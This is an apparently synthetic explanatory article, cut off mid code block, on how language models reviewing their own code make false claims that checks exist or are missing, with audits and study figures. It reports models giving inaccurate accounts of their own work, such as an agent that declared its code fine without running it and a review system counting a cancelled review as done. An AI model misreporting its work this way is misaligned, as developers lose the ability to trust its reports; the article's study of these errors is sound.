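# Self-review of code by language models: why reviews describe checks that the code does not contain

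## What self-review is and what the error looks like

Self-review is a language model's assessment of code that the same model wrote. In code review, a reviewer reads a change to a program before anyone relies on it, looks for mistakes, writes comments and decides whether the change can go in. For most of the history of software the reviewer was another programmer, but large language models now do a good part of this work. According to OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding tool Codex, Codex reviews every proposed change to code at OpenAI. Since the same models also write code, a model often reviews what it wrote a minute earlier.

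When a language model reviews its own code, it can make false statements, including some about checks. A check, also called a guard, is code that tests a condition and stops or alters execution when the condition fails, such as a line that refuses a withdrawal larger than the account balance. The model may write that a function validates its input when no line does so. A developer who reads only the review then relies on a protection that does not exist.

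### How a model reads code

Before a model processes code, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, short strings of characters that each have a number. The splits depend on how often strings occur in text, so they often don't match the programming language's own units, such as names, operators and brackets. For example, Python treats `row_count` as one name, but a model may receive it as two or three tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) tested nine code models on bug fixing, summarisation and translation, and found that this mismatch affected all nine and persisted in larger models. It did not test code review, so the result only hints at what happens in reviews.

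The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes a code review by the same procedure as a recipe or a poem, and nothing in that procedure runs the code. A sentence in a review such as "an index of 5 raises an error" is therefore a prediction, though it may well be right, since models have learned a great deal about how code behaves.

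Tools let a language model run code as well as read it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a system that puts a language model in a loop where it can read and write files, run commands and tests, and try again until it reaches a goal. In each turn of the loop, according to the slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, the model chooses a step, a surrounding program (the harness) passes the command to the operating system, and the output, such as "2 failed, 14 passed", comes back as more text for the model to read.

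An agent with tools may still not use them. The same slides describe an experiment by the software company LangChain, whose standard agent wrote a solution, "re-read its own code, confirmed it looks ok, and stopped". LangChain made several changes to the harness, including a rule that the agent must run a verification pass before it finishes. With the same model, gpt-5.2-codex, the score on 89 terminal tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5, and according to the slides, this rule contributed the most.

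### The review prompt

A prompt is the text that tells a model what to do. The current form of self-review prompts originated largely in two papers from the spring of 2023.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, write feedback on the draft, and then rewrite the draft in light of the feedback. In their notation M is the model, x is the task, y<sub>t</sub> is draft number t, fb<sub>t</sub> is the feedback on it, each p is an instruction with a few worked examples, and ‖ joins texts end to end:

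fb<sub>t</sub> = M(p<sub>fb</sub> ‖ x ‖ y<sub>t</sub>)

y<sub>t+1</sub> = M(p<sub>refine</sub> ‖ x ‖ y<sub>0</sub> ‖ fb<sub>0</sub> ‖ … ‖ y<sub>t</sub> ‖ fb<sub>t</sub>)

The loop ran for at most four rounds. M is the same model in both lines, so the loop gets no outside information about whether the draft is right. It still helped on some tasks. In a code optimisation task, GPT-4 sped up 27.3% of programs without the loop and 36.0% with it. On maths problems the score barely changed (92.9% to 93.1%), and the researchers traced this to the feedback step, where the model could not tell whether there was an error. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. That figure is for maths, not code, but it is an early sign of the problem.

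Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, added a step in which the model explains its own code. The idea comes from rubber duck debugging, in which a programmer explains code line by line to a rubber duck until the mistake becomes obvious. In one example, the model must write a database query to find customers who have both an "On Road" and a "Shipped" order. Its first query joined the two conditions with OR. The model correctly explained that this would return customers with either status, compared that with the question, and concluded that the query was wrong. The second query used AND to require both statuses of a single order, which is impossible. The third query was correct.

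In that database task, the researchers ran each query and showed the model the result. Elsewhere they asked models to write "execution traces", line-by-line accounts of what a program does on a given input. They point out that the model generates these traces without access to the program's real intermediate states. Such a trace is a prediction of what the program would do, although it looks like a record of a run.

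A self-review prompt today typically asks for some version of these steps:

1. Restate the task, so that there is something to compare the code with.
2. Comment on each line or block.
3. List the defects.
4. Give a verdict, such as correct or incorrect, safe or vulnerable.
5. Revise the code if the verdict is bad.

Some prompts give detailed instructions for the middle steps of a review. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) prints a prompt that instructs the model to examine a solution step by step, copy out the exact parts that are wrong, continue after the first error, and treat a contradiction between the code and its explanation as an error. By 2026, self-review had also become routine for coding agents. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a team at OpenAI that instructs Codex to review its own changes, request reviews from other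 agents, and repeat until all the agent reviewers are satisfied.

Steps 1 to 3 are a form of chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes prompting for such steps as a way to improve performance on complex tasks. In a line-by-line review, the prompt asks for a comment on every line or block before the verdict. Each comment becomes part of the model's input for the text that follows, so a false comment on line 4 is still in the input when the model writes the verdict.

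A review's rationale is the explanation it gives for its verdict, and it can be wrong even when the verdict is correct. *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of how models detect security flaws in real-world code, found that 30.3% of their correct verdicts rested on hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning. The models were not reviewing their own work, so this figure is not a rate for self-review. It does mean that the number of correct verdicts is a poor measure of whether the rationales are true.

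To check whether a verdict is correct, researchers need an oracle, an independent way to establish the right answer, such as a test suite, a formal proof or a record of a real run. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), researchers had models translate 60 snippets from Python 2, an old version of the language, into Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in the old version and 2.5 in the new one, so a translation can look perfect but behave differently. The oracle ran each translation and compared its results with the old behaviour, including the type of number returned, because Python treats 2 and 2.0 as equal and comparing values alone would have missed some changes. The researchers then asked the same model, in a separate call, to answer YES or NO to whether its translation preserved the behaviour. An oracle like this can check that answer, but not a paragraph of reasons for it.

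### Four ways to arrange a review

People use the word "review" for several arrangements, which differ in who does the judging and what the judge gets to see.

The easiest way to have a model review its own code is to ask in the same conversation. The model's context then contains the instructions, its earlier reasoning, the abandoned drafts and the code. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) uses this as its baseline because it is what most people do.

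A review in a fresh conversation is still self-review, because the same model does it, even though it has no record of having written the work. In Song's procedure, the user gives a new session only the finished work and a prompt that asks about factual accuracy, contradictions, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and omissions. Song also tested a version in which the new session receives the original instructions too. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, recommends a reviewer that sees only the change and the criteria for judging it, although Song's corrected results show a robust advantage for the fresh session only over a second review in the old one.

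Review by another model is distinct from self-review, though the two often appear together. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026) describes a project in which Claude Code wrote the software and then called Codex, in a fresh context, to look for faults in it. Codex had to describe each problem, give a concrete scenario in which the program would fail, and propose a correction. A second round, after the fixes, found more problems. The paper acknowledges that this does not make the reviewer formally independent. Confirming that a review took place can also be difficult. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system that sends work by one company's agent to another company's model for review, and tests showed that the system could count a cancelled review as a completed one.

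In repair guided by test results, the model doesn't have to judge whether its code is correct. Someone runs the code and gives the model the failed tests or error messages, and the model tries again. When Chen and colleagues had models translate C++ into Python, each problem came with ten tests, and the debugging loop started only if the translation failed at least one. Claude Code users can set up something similar with a script that blocks the agent from ending its turn until the tests pass, although Anthropic notes that the agent can stop anyway after eight consecutive blocks.

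Commercial tools combine these arrangements. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the Copilot agent scans its new code with CodeQL, a program that searches for known kinds of security flaw, and also reviews the code, then tries to fix any problems either one finds. If the final code is better, an outsider can't easily tell whether the scan or the review improved it.

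### What the error looks like

The following Python function, invented for illustration, opens a named file in a folder, splits the file into rows and returns the row the caller asked for.

```python
import os

def read_row(folder, name, index):
    with open(os.path.join(folder, name)) as f:
        rows = f.read().splitlines()
    if index >= len(rows):
        raise IndexError("no such row")
    return rows[index]
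```

The function contains one check, the line that begins with `if`. Python numbers rows from 0, so a file with three rows has rows 0, 1 and 2, and the check stops a request for row 3 or above. Now suppose that a model reviews this function and the review includes these three sentences, also invented:

- "Out-of-range indexes are rejected."
- "The file name is sanitised."
- "The index is never compared with the length."

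All three are false. "Out-of-range indexes are rejected" is probably the easiest to believe because it is half true. Large indexes do raise the error, but −1 passes the check because it is smaller than the number of rows. Python counts negative indexes from the end, so the function returns the last row without raising an error. Although −1 is a legal index in Python, a caller who asks for row −1 of a file has most likely made a mistake, which the function doesn't catch.

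"The file name is sanitised" has no basis in the code. Sanitising a file name means removing or rejecting the parts that could do harm. Here the name goes straight into the path, so a caller who passes `../passwords.txt` gets a row from a file outside the folder, if such a file exists. "The index is never compared with the length" is the opposite error, because the `if` line makes that comparison.

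Models are better known for a different error in code, inventing library functions. If the last line had been `return rows.fetch(index)`, the program would have stopped with an error the first time it reached that line, because Python lists have no `fetch` method. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that such inventions do little harm because running the code exposes them, and an agent that runs its own code can often correct them without help. He worries more about mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches, and he contrasts code with ordinary prose, where a reader has to check the facts.

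A review isn't executed, so a false statement in it doesn't change how the function behaves or make any test fail. A developer can test a statement, for example by calling the function with −1 and expecting an error, but has to doubt it first, and has little reason to if the review describes the check as complete. A false claim that a check exists is also harder to refute than a false claim that one is missing. A reader can refute "the index is never compared with the length" by pointing to the line that compares them. Refuting "the file name is sanitised" requires reading the whole function and, in a real program, any code that calls it, since the cleaning might happen there.

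This is partly why the error is expensive to study. Until recently, according to *HalluJudge* (2026), experienced human annotators were the only reliable standard for judging whether a model's review comments were correct. One such manual inspection suggests that the example above is realistic. For *To Err is Machine* (2024), researchers read 300 responses in which 14 models explained why they considered code vulnerable. Of the 159 responses that explained a bounds check (whether an index is within range) or a NULL check (whether a pointer leads anywhere), 80 got it wrong. The models were judging code they had not written, and the 80 include every kind of misunderstanding of a check, so the number of invented checks must be lower.

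## False claims about checks, and how they differ from other review errors

A reviewer who overlooks a check makes a different error from one who describes a check correctly but gets the arithmetic wrong. To count either error, researchers need definitions that two people would apply the same way.

### Definitions

A false presence claim is an incorrect statement that the code contains a check, and a false absence claim is an incorrect statement that it lacks one. Neither label is standard in the literature.

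To decide whether a claim about a check is true, a reader has to know which value the claim is about, which condition the check is supposed to test, and which code should contain it. In "the function rejects negative indexes", the value is the index, the condition is that the index is at least zero, and the code is the function. The claim is true if some line in the function tests that condition and stops or alters execution when the condition fails. If no line does, it is a false presence claim. "The function handles its input safely" names no condition, so it is too vague to classify as true or false.

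The table sorts six sentences about `read_row`, the function from the earlier example that returns one row of a file. The last four contain other errors that are easy to confuse with false claims about whether a check exists.

| Sentence in the review | What is wrong with it | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "The function sanitises the file name." | No line does this. | False presence claim |
| "The function never compares the index with the number of rows." | The `if` line does this. | False absence claim |
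| "The function rejects every out-of-range index." | The check exists, but −1 gets past it. | Overstated coverage |
| "The check refuses any index that is at least the number of rows, so a request for row 0 of an empty file gets through." | The description of the check is right, but 0 is at least 0, so the check refuses the request. | Wrong conclusion from a check correctly read |
| "The `if` line limits large indexes. Since nothing limits large indexes, the function may fail." | Both sentences can't be true. | Self-contradiction |
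| "The caller only passes file names from a fixed list." | The caller is out of view, so a reader can't tell. | Unverifiable claim |

Whether a false claim counts as overstated coverage or false presence depends partly on its wording. Suppose a function rejects indexes that are too large but does not check for negative ones. A review that says the function "rejects every out-of-range index" overstates what an existing check covers, while a review that says it "rejects negative indexes" describes a check that does not exist. A model could write either sentence about the same code, so the count of false presence claims would change with its phrasing.

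Wrong conclusions can be hard even for experts to identify. *To Err is Machine* gives an example in which GPT-4 reviewed a C function that allocates memory for a table. The function stops if either dimension of the table is above 32,766. GPT-4 described this check correctly, but objected that the size calculation could still exceed what a 32-bit number can hold, causing the program to allocate too little memory. The researchers counted this objection as a mistake in integer arithmetic, but their own arithmetic appears to be wrong. The largest possible size is 32,767 × 32,767 × 8 bytes, or 8,589,410,312, which is about twice the 32-bit limit of 4,294,967,295. The paper prints this product in hexadecimal without its leading digit, which makes it seem to fit. The size would just fit if pointers took 4 bytes instead of 8, so GPT-4's objection may well be correct on a machine with 8-byte pointers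 if the program keeps the size in 32 bits.

A review that contradicts itself usually also contains one of the other errors. If it states that the code checks a variable and later that the code doesn't, one statement is a false presence or false absence claim. Researchers who label each sentence would record that false claim, but those who give each review a single label might record only the contradiction.

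An unverifiable claim may be true. In another example from *To Err is Machine*, a model warned that an error would occur if `N_FDC` was negative. The capitals suggest a configuration constant, here the number of floppy-disk controllers, which should never be negative. The researchers reasonably called the warning a failure of common knowledge, but a reader would need to see the line that sets `N_FDC`, not just its name, to be sure. The opposite of an unverifiable claim is a grounded one, which a reader can confirm from the code the reviewer saw.

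### Hard cases

Programs often have checks in places where the definitions are less easy to apply.

Suppose `read_row` builds its path with `safe_join(folder, name)`, and the reviewer has not seen `safe_join`. The reviewer can't verify the claim "`safe_join` rejects names that lead outside the folder", even if the function's name suggests it, or the claim "Nothing checks the file name". The reviewer can only say that `read_row` itself has no such check.

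An agent can wrongly report that something is missing even when it can open the file that contains it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, describe a case from the Linux kernel in which Claude Code had access to the whole project and warned that a function could return without releasing memory. The warning was false because the function's caller releases that memory when the call fails. Releasing memory is not a check, but an agent can overlook a check in the caller in the same way.

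**Validation by a framework.** A web framework is ready-made code that receives requests and passes them to the programmer's functions. Some frameworks let the programmer declare that an index must be a whole number of at least 0, and then reject requests that break this rule before the function runs. If the reviewer can see the declaration and the framework enforces it, "the program rejects negative indexes" is true even without an `if` statement, and "nothing validates the index" is a false absence claim. If the rule is in a configuration file that the reviewer hasn't seen, both claims are unverifiable.

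Sometimes the code doesn't need the missing check. In Li and colleagues' study, the conventional analyser CodeQL, which uses no language model, produced 6,345 warnings about possible NULL pointers in the multimedia project gpac. Of these, 4,827 came from calls to functions that, by project convention, guarantee never to return NULL. The calling code therefore doesn't test for NULL, and a warning that the check is missing is true but irrelevant.

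**A check after the value is used.** In this C fragment, the program reads the table before it tests the index.

```c
int value = table[i];
if (i >= n)
    return -1;
```

"The function checks `i` against `n`" is true, but the check comes after the read and so can't make it safe. "The function checks `i` before it reads the table" is a false presence claim, because there is no check before the read.

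If a NULL check sits inside a block that begins with `if (0)`, the program always skips it. The statement "the function contains a NULL check" is then true but irrelevant, and "the function stops when the pointer is NULL" is false. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted dead blocks of this kind into functions and made six other changes that don't affect behaviour, such as new names and extra spaces. Models they had trained to give a verdict without reasoning lost between 3.86 and 7.21 points of F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed flaws and false alarms. These losses cover all seven changes together, so the share due to dead code is unknown.

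Whether code runs can also depend on how someone builds or starts the program. Python skips every `assert` statement when it starts with the `-O` option, so a reviewer cannot verify a claim that an `assert` protects a function without knowing how the program starts. Li and colleagues describe a model's related mistake about the text editor Vim, which has separate versions of one function for two operating systems. No build contains both, but the model reasoned as if the program called one and then the other.

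Late and dead checks also make absence claims hard to judge. The claim "there is no check" is literally false in both cases, but the warning it supports is correct. An auditor who judges only the wording would mark a useful warning as an error. It is better to ask which operation the claim refers to and whether a check protects it.

The same question helps with a flaw that Claude Code missed in the image-processing program ImageMagick. A function reserves memory at line 2770 and, if something goes wrong, returns at line 2785 without releasing it. Claude Code treated this path as safe because of a release at line 2831, which the program never reaches after the early return. The function does release the memory in some runs, but the claim that it does so on this path is false. That claim is the closest to a false presence claim among the study's printed examples, although it concerns a release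 rather than a check, and the release does exist elsewhere in the function.

### What researchers have counted

*To Err is Machine* has more than one version. The earlier figure of 80 wrong explanations comes from a version with 14 models. Another version covers 11 models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Code Llama, and gives more detail on how the researchers judged the explanations. They asked the models whether each of 100 functions from open-source projects was vulnerable, and to explain their reasoning when they answered yes. Three of the researchers independently rated 287 explanations and agreed completely on 83% of them.

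The researchers found at least one error in 57% of the explanations. Of the 159 that discussed a bounds or NULL check, 76 (48%) were wrong about it. The error rate was much lower for every other code feature the researchers counted this way. It was 10% for string operations and between 2% and 8% for integer arithmetic, pointers, memory allocation and indexing. These models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, but checks were clearly a particular weakness for them.

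The 48% is not a false presence rate. The printed examples are mostly false absence claims. In one, the model StarChat-β wrote that a function used a pointer without checking it for NULL, but the function's second line checked it. This is unsurprising because the researchers asked for explanations only of functions that the model had called vulnerable, and a missing check is a natural reason to call code vulnerable. A false presence claim would more naturally appear in an explanation of why code is safe, and the study collected none of those. The false presence rate in such explanations could be higher or lower than 48%.

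The same study also tested the models on 50 pairs of functions, each with a flawed and a fixed version. On average, the models gave the same answer for both versions in 76% of pairs, got both right in 16%, and got both wrong in 8%. Guessing without regard to the fix would produce about as many pairs with both right as with both wrong, so the models detected some difference between the versions, but not much. The identical answers don't show which kind of false claim the models would have made. A model that calls both versions vulnerable may have overlooked an added check, while one that calls both safe may have treated the flawed version as if it contained the check, or may not have considered the check at all.

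Huang and colleagues sorted errors differently. They trained five small open models on examples of vulnerable and harmless functions, then had another model, Qwen3.5-plus, read the reasoning behind wrong verdicts and assign each failure to one of eight categories:

- misreading the order in which code runs
- wrong beliefs about library functions
- ignoring the code's wider context, including validation elsewhere
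- mistakes about data types and arithmetic
- naming the wrong type of vulnerability
- mistakes about concurrency and the lifetime of objects
- misjudging which data is trustworthy or sanitised
- inventing code that isn't there

No category covers only false claims about checks. A check that a model made up could be labelled equally well as invented code or as misjudged sanitisation, and the latter also includes the opposite mistake of treating sanitised data as dangerous. Each failure received only one label, so adding up the categories doesn't give a rate for either kind of false claim. The most common category overall was naming the wrong type of vulnerability, which a model can do even when it has read every check correctly.

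The category for ignored context probably also includes some claims that could not be checked from the function alone, which makes them unverifiable under the definitions above. The models saw only the function, but Qwen3.5-plus compared their reasoning with reference explanations by a model that had also seen the correct answer, the project's name and the developer's message about the change.

Li and colleagues' study (January 2026, since updated with newer models) measures how often tools overlook protections in whole projects. The researchers ran five specialised detectors that use language models, two coding agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and four conventional analysers on 24 open-source projects or parts of them. Codex judged 6,442 of the resulting warnings and classified the causes of 5,896 false alarms. The researchers checked samples of both by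 hand, and their classifications of causes matched Codex's 88% of the time.

About 9% of the false alarms (543) occurred mainly because the tool overlooked a guard, a sanitiser, or a line that initialises a value or releases a resource. The researchers present this as a frequent weakness of language models, and it accounts for 19 of Claude Code's 103 false alarms and 3 of Codex's 9. However, adding up their table gives similar shares for tools with a language model (362 of 4,008 false alarms, or 9.0%) and conventional analysers (181 of 1,888, or 9.6%). A single detector produced almost half of the 4,008, so the 9.0% is a poor guide to a typical tool, but the similar shares do suggest that overlooking protections isn't peculiar to language models.

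The 9% probably understates how often tools overlook protections. Each false alarm was assigned only one main cause, and the first cause considered was a different mistake, treating a harmless line as relevant to a vulnerability. That cause was assigned to 63% of the false alarms, some of which may also have involved an overlooked guard. However, the 543 include overlooked releases and initialisations, which aren't checks, so that number may overstate how often tools overlook checks in particular.

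A false presence claim that leads a tool to stay silent can't produce a false alarm, so missed flaws are a better place to look for such claims. On 110 known flaws in C and C++ projects, Codex missed 44 and Claude Code missed 45. The researchers attribute 40 of each agent's misses to the agent either not recognising important functions, such as those that allocate and release memory, or recognising them but not examining the relevant places where the code used them. An agent that never examines a piece of code makes no claim about its checks, so someone has to read what the agent wrote to establish whether a missed flaw involved a false presence claim.

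### What the errors cost

When a review falsely claims that a check is absent, somebody has to read the code, find the check and dismiss the warning. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 person-hours inspecting 355 warnings by hand, or about 25 minutes per warning, although part of that time went into working out why the tools had erred. The burden also depends on the tool. In the C and C++ projects, 40 of Claude Code's 54 warnings were false, compared with 2 of Codex's 22, counting false alarms of every kind.

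If a developer adds a missing check and the model overlooks it, the next review can repeat a warning that is no longer correct. In self-review, the model may then add a duplicate check. The duplicate is mostly clutter, but any unnecessary change could break something.

A false presence claim hides a defect, which may remain until the program fails or an attacker finds it. The harm varies widely. For example, a false claim that `read_row` sanitises the file name is harmless if every name comes from a fixed list, but it could help a serious security flaw get through review if the names come from strangers on the internet.

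False claims that a check is present are also harder to collect, because they raise no alarm for anyone to investigate. To find them, researchers also have to read the reasoning behind "safe" verdicts, including the correct ones.

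## Measuring the error by auditing what reviews say

A study that scores only verdicts can't detect false claims about checks, because a correct verdict can rest on a false reason. Finding these claims requires comparing each statement in the review with the code.

### How an audit works

Here is another invented review of `read_row`: "The function opens the named file and splits it into rows. It sanitises the file name and raises an error when the index is too large. The caller has already confirmed that the folder exists."

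The auditor first splits the review into claims that can each be true or false on their own. The review's second sentence contains a false claim and a true one, so a single label for the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them. The auditor then finds the code that each claim refers to and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

| Claim | Relevant code | Label |
|---|---|---|
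| The function opens the named file. | the call to `open` | Supported |
| It splits the file into rows. | the call to `splitlines` | Supported |
| It sanitises the file name. | everything before the file opens | Contradicted |
| It raises an error when the index is too large. | the `if` line and the line below it | Supported |
| The caller has confirmed that the folder exists. | not shown | Unverifiable |

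The third claim takes the most work, because the auditor has to read all the code where the sanitising could happen.

A second person then labels the same claims without seeing the first person's labels. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who call almost everything "supported" will agree most of the time by luck. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance:

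κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Suppose two auditors label 100 claims, each calls 90 supported and 10 contradicted, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce an agreement rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. This mediocre score is appropriate because the auditors agree on only 5 of the 15 claims that at least one of them labeled contradicted. Even a high kappa doesn't guarantee correct labels, since both auditors can make the same mistake.

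### Comments on code changes

Full audits of this kind are rare because they take a long time. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, gave each review comment a single label instead. They trained three small models, CCT5 (220 million parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, to comment on changes to open-source projects. Two of the researchers labelled each model's comments on 264 changes, for a total of 792 comments.

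Their flowchart starts with the comment that a human reviewer wrote on the same change. If the model's comment means the same thing, it is not a hallucination. Otherwise the annotators ask whether it obviously departs from the code, from the task or from its own logic. A comment that doesn't is either informative or too generic to be useful, and one that does gets a type of hallucination:

- it conflicts with the code
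- it makes no sense in itself
- it copies the input
- it isn't a review at all, for example because it only describes the change
- it goes wrong in some other way

If the annotators would need facts from outside the change to decide, they choose "unsure".

Depending on the model, 42.8% to 47.0% of comments were hallucinations, a figure given as approximately 50% in the abstract. About a quarter of all comments (23.9% to 26.5%) conflicted with the code. This category is the most relevant to checks, but it covers much more than checks. In one case, CCT5 suggested renaming `orderPathKey`, a name that doesn't appear anywhere in the change.

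The category is also skewed towards false absence claims. The researchers define it as pointing out a problem that doesn't exist, proposing a solution the code already contains, or violating programming common sense. In their example, a model recommends `Trim()`, which removes surrounding spaces, for new code that already calls it. False presence claims would rarely appear in this data because the models' task was to find problems. If a model did write "the input is properly validated", the annotators could have classified it as a compliment, which their guidelines count as uninformative, or as a failure to review.

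The result also depends on whether the "unsure" comments are counted. They made up 22.0% of CCT5's output, 41.3% of Llama's and 43.2% of Qwen's. For Llama, 23.9% of all comments conflicted with the code, or 40.7% if the unsure ones are excluded. Comments with several sentences took the label of their worst sentence, so a comment with one false statement among five counts the same as one that is entirely false.

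Agreement between the annotators on review comments was poor at first, with a kappa of 0.36 in the first trial round and 0.56 in the second, after they had refined the guidelines. Kappa reached 0.98 after they discussed their disagreements, but the labels were then no longer independent, so the earlier scores better indicate how hard the task is.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether software could find the hallucinations. They tried 26 measures, including a model's confidence in the comment's words and how strongly each part of the code had influenced those words. They compared the measures by ROC-AUC, the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen hallucinated comment higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect measure 100%. The best single measure reached 56.6% on review comments. A statistical model that combined several measures reached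 69.1%, so it still ranked about three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

The combined detector also labelled 82.7% of comments correctly, but a program that called every comment a hallucination would have done almost as well. The test left out the unsure and uninformative comments, and about 81% of the rest were hallucinations.

One example suggests why confidence is a poor guide. Qwen2.5 recommended passing `tlsClientConfig` to the function `d.dial`, although both the old and the new code already did so. The actual change added `false`, which had little influence on the comment. The names the model copied from the code received high confidence scores and would probably reassure a reader too.

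*HalluJudge* replaces these measures with a language model that reads the comment and the change. Its definition is closer to a claim-by-claim audit. For a comment C made up of claims c:

G(c) = 1 if the code change fully supports c, and 0 otherwise

C is hallucinated if G(c) = 0 for at least one c

The paper uses only two labels, so an unverifiable claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a change passes a user's ID to `getUserAsync`, and the review comment warns of an SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The paper labels this a hallucination because the change contains no query. However, `getUserAsync` could build a query in code that isn't shown, so the warning would be unverifiable under the three labels above.

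The researchers collected 143 comments that Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 had written on code changes at the software company Atlassian. Human annotators judged 32 of them (22%) to be hallucinated, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.84 over three rounds. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 then judged the same comments with four different prompts. With the simplest prompt, each model gave a score from 0 (fully aligned with the change) to 4 (completely misaligned). With the most elaborate, it argued for and against the comment being grounded, matched each claim to lines of code, and considered whether the comment went beyond the change.

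The best of the eight combinations, Gemini 3 with the elaborate prompt, reached an F1 of 0.85 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the worst reached 0.67. The abstract mentions a cost of $0.009 per comment alongside the 0.85, but that cost belongs to the simplest prompt, which scored 0.82. The number of hallucinations the best version caught is also unclear. Its reported recall, the share of hallucinated comments found, is also 0.85, but 85% of the 32 hallucinated comments is 27.2, which is not a whole number. The scores are probably averages, perhaps over both hallucinated and sound comments.

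A test on live comments was less encouraging. Atlassian's developers had reacted to 557 comments with a thumbs up or down, and 66% of the reactions were positive. Among the comments that the judge accepted, 67% to 72% had positive reactions, depending on the set-up, so filtering out the rest would have raised the share of liked comments only slightly. It would also have removed 35% to 47% of the comments that developers liked. A thumbs up doesn't prove that a comment is true, but these results are not strong evidence for the filter.

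### Explanations behind correct verdicts

False presence claims are more likely in a full explanation than in a short comment about a problem. *Beyond True or False* describes a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a C function as vulnerable but misidentified the flaw, which was a call to `strncpy` that read past the end of a buffer. The model attributed the vulnerability to a missing bounds check in a later call to `sprintf`, and described the `strncpy` call as a partial protection. A developer who trusted this explanation would fix the wrong line. The description of `strncpy` is close to a false presence claim because it says the faulty line makes the code safer.

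The study's main finding is that 30.3% of correct verdicts (725 of 2,394) came with flawed reasoning. It tested ten models, none of them recent, ranging from small ones such as Llama 3.2-3B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model judged 228 pieces of code, half with a known vulnerability and half with the fix, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of flaw to look for. GPT-5 then compared the root cause in each explanation with a reference diagnosis. It found a mismatch in 34.6% of correct verdicts with the basic prompt and 26.1% with the prompt that named the flaw type. When the researchers labeled 400 explanations by hand, they disagreed with 9% of GPT-5's mismatches and 1.5% of its matches.

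This figure isn't a rate of false claims, because GPT-5 compared only the root cause, and an explanation could invent a check and still count as a match. Also, the 2,394 correct verdicts are only 52.5% of the 4,560 that the models gave, and guessing would have produced about 50%. Many of them must have been lucky, and a lucky verdict is unlikely to come with a sound explanation.

The 30.3% rate also has a problem with its denominator, the 1,172 correct verdicts the models gave with the basic prompt. The models were given vulnerable code only 1,140 times (114 cases for each of ten models), so some of the correct verdicts must be "safe" verdicts on fixed code. The study's scoring scheme doesn't grade the reasoning behind those "safe" verdicts. If none of them could count as a mismatch, the rate among correct "vulnerable" verdicts is higher than 30.3%, and the figure leaves out the explanations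 most likely to contain false presence claims.

The researchers derived 12 kinds of failure from the hand-coded explanations, and GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 mismatches into them. One kind is ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as an existing check, which DeepSeek-V3 did 109 times. This resembles falsely claiming that a check is missing. Another kind, inventing variables, function calls or dependencies, was less common (21 cases for Grok 4). Invented checks have no category of their own, so the data doesn't include a count of them.

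The same paper proposes a remedy called DAGVul, which trains a model to write its reasoning as a graph in which each step lists the earlier steps it depends on. The first steps may state only facts from the code, such as the size of a buffer, and later steps draw inferences from them. The final step concludes either that the code is vulnerable or that existing guards make it safe. After learning the format from 8,157 examples, the model received rewards for producing a complete graph and for reaching a conclusion that another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged to match the reference.

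On 114 pieces of code, DAGVul raised the reasoning F1 of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 53.9 with the basic prompt to 71.0. Similar training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 58.1, which suggests that the graph helped. But the trained model still missed or misexplained 42% of the vulnerabilities, and two untrained agents that could look through the whole project scored higher (78.5 for Claude Code and 81.4 for Codex). Neither reward compares the first steps with the source code, so a model could list a nonexistent check as one of its "facts" without penalty if its conclusion was right.

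In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had more recent models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemma-4-26b and Claude Sonnet 5) review 64 pairs of functions. Each pair contained a vulnerable version and a fixed version. The vulnerability was always a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory that it has already released. Two security experts audited the models' explanations.

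According to the abstract, approximately 60% of correct vulnerability verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. In the paper's account of the audit, 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model, contained an unverifiable claim about project conventions or about functions the model hadn't seen. Of the claims that cited outside knowledge, such as a known vulnerability, 55% to 61% were wrong. Most of the claims citing such knowledge came from Claude Sonnet 5, which cited it in 44% of its responses, while the other three models almost never did. Neither range is a share of correct verdicts, so the abstract's 60% is hard to interpret.

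In one of the unverifiable claims, Claude Sonnet 5 relied on an assumption in place of a missing check. It wrote that a Linux kernel function was safe because the kernel always calls it with a valid argument. If that is true, the function may not need a check, but nothing in the code the model saw could confirm it.

Hu and colleagues built a system called VERA to find such errors automatically. Their main example, simplified here, is a C function that removes an entry `e` from a cache.

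```c
cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {
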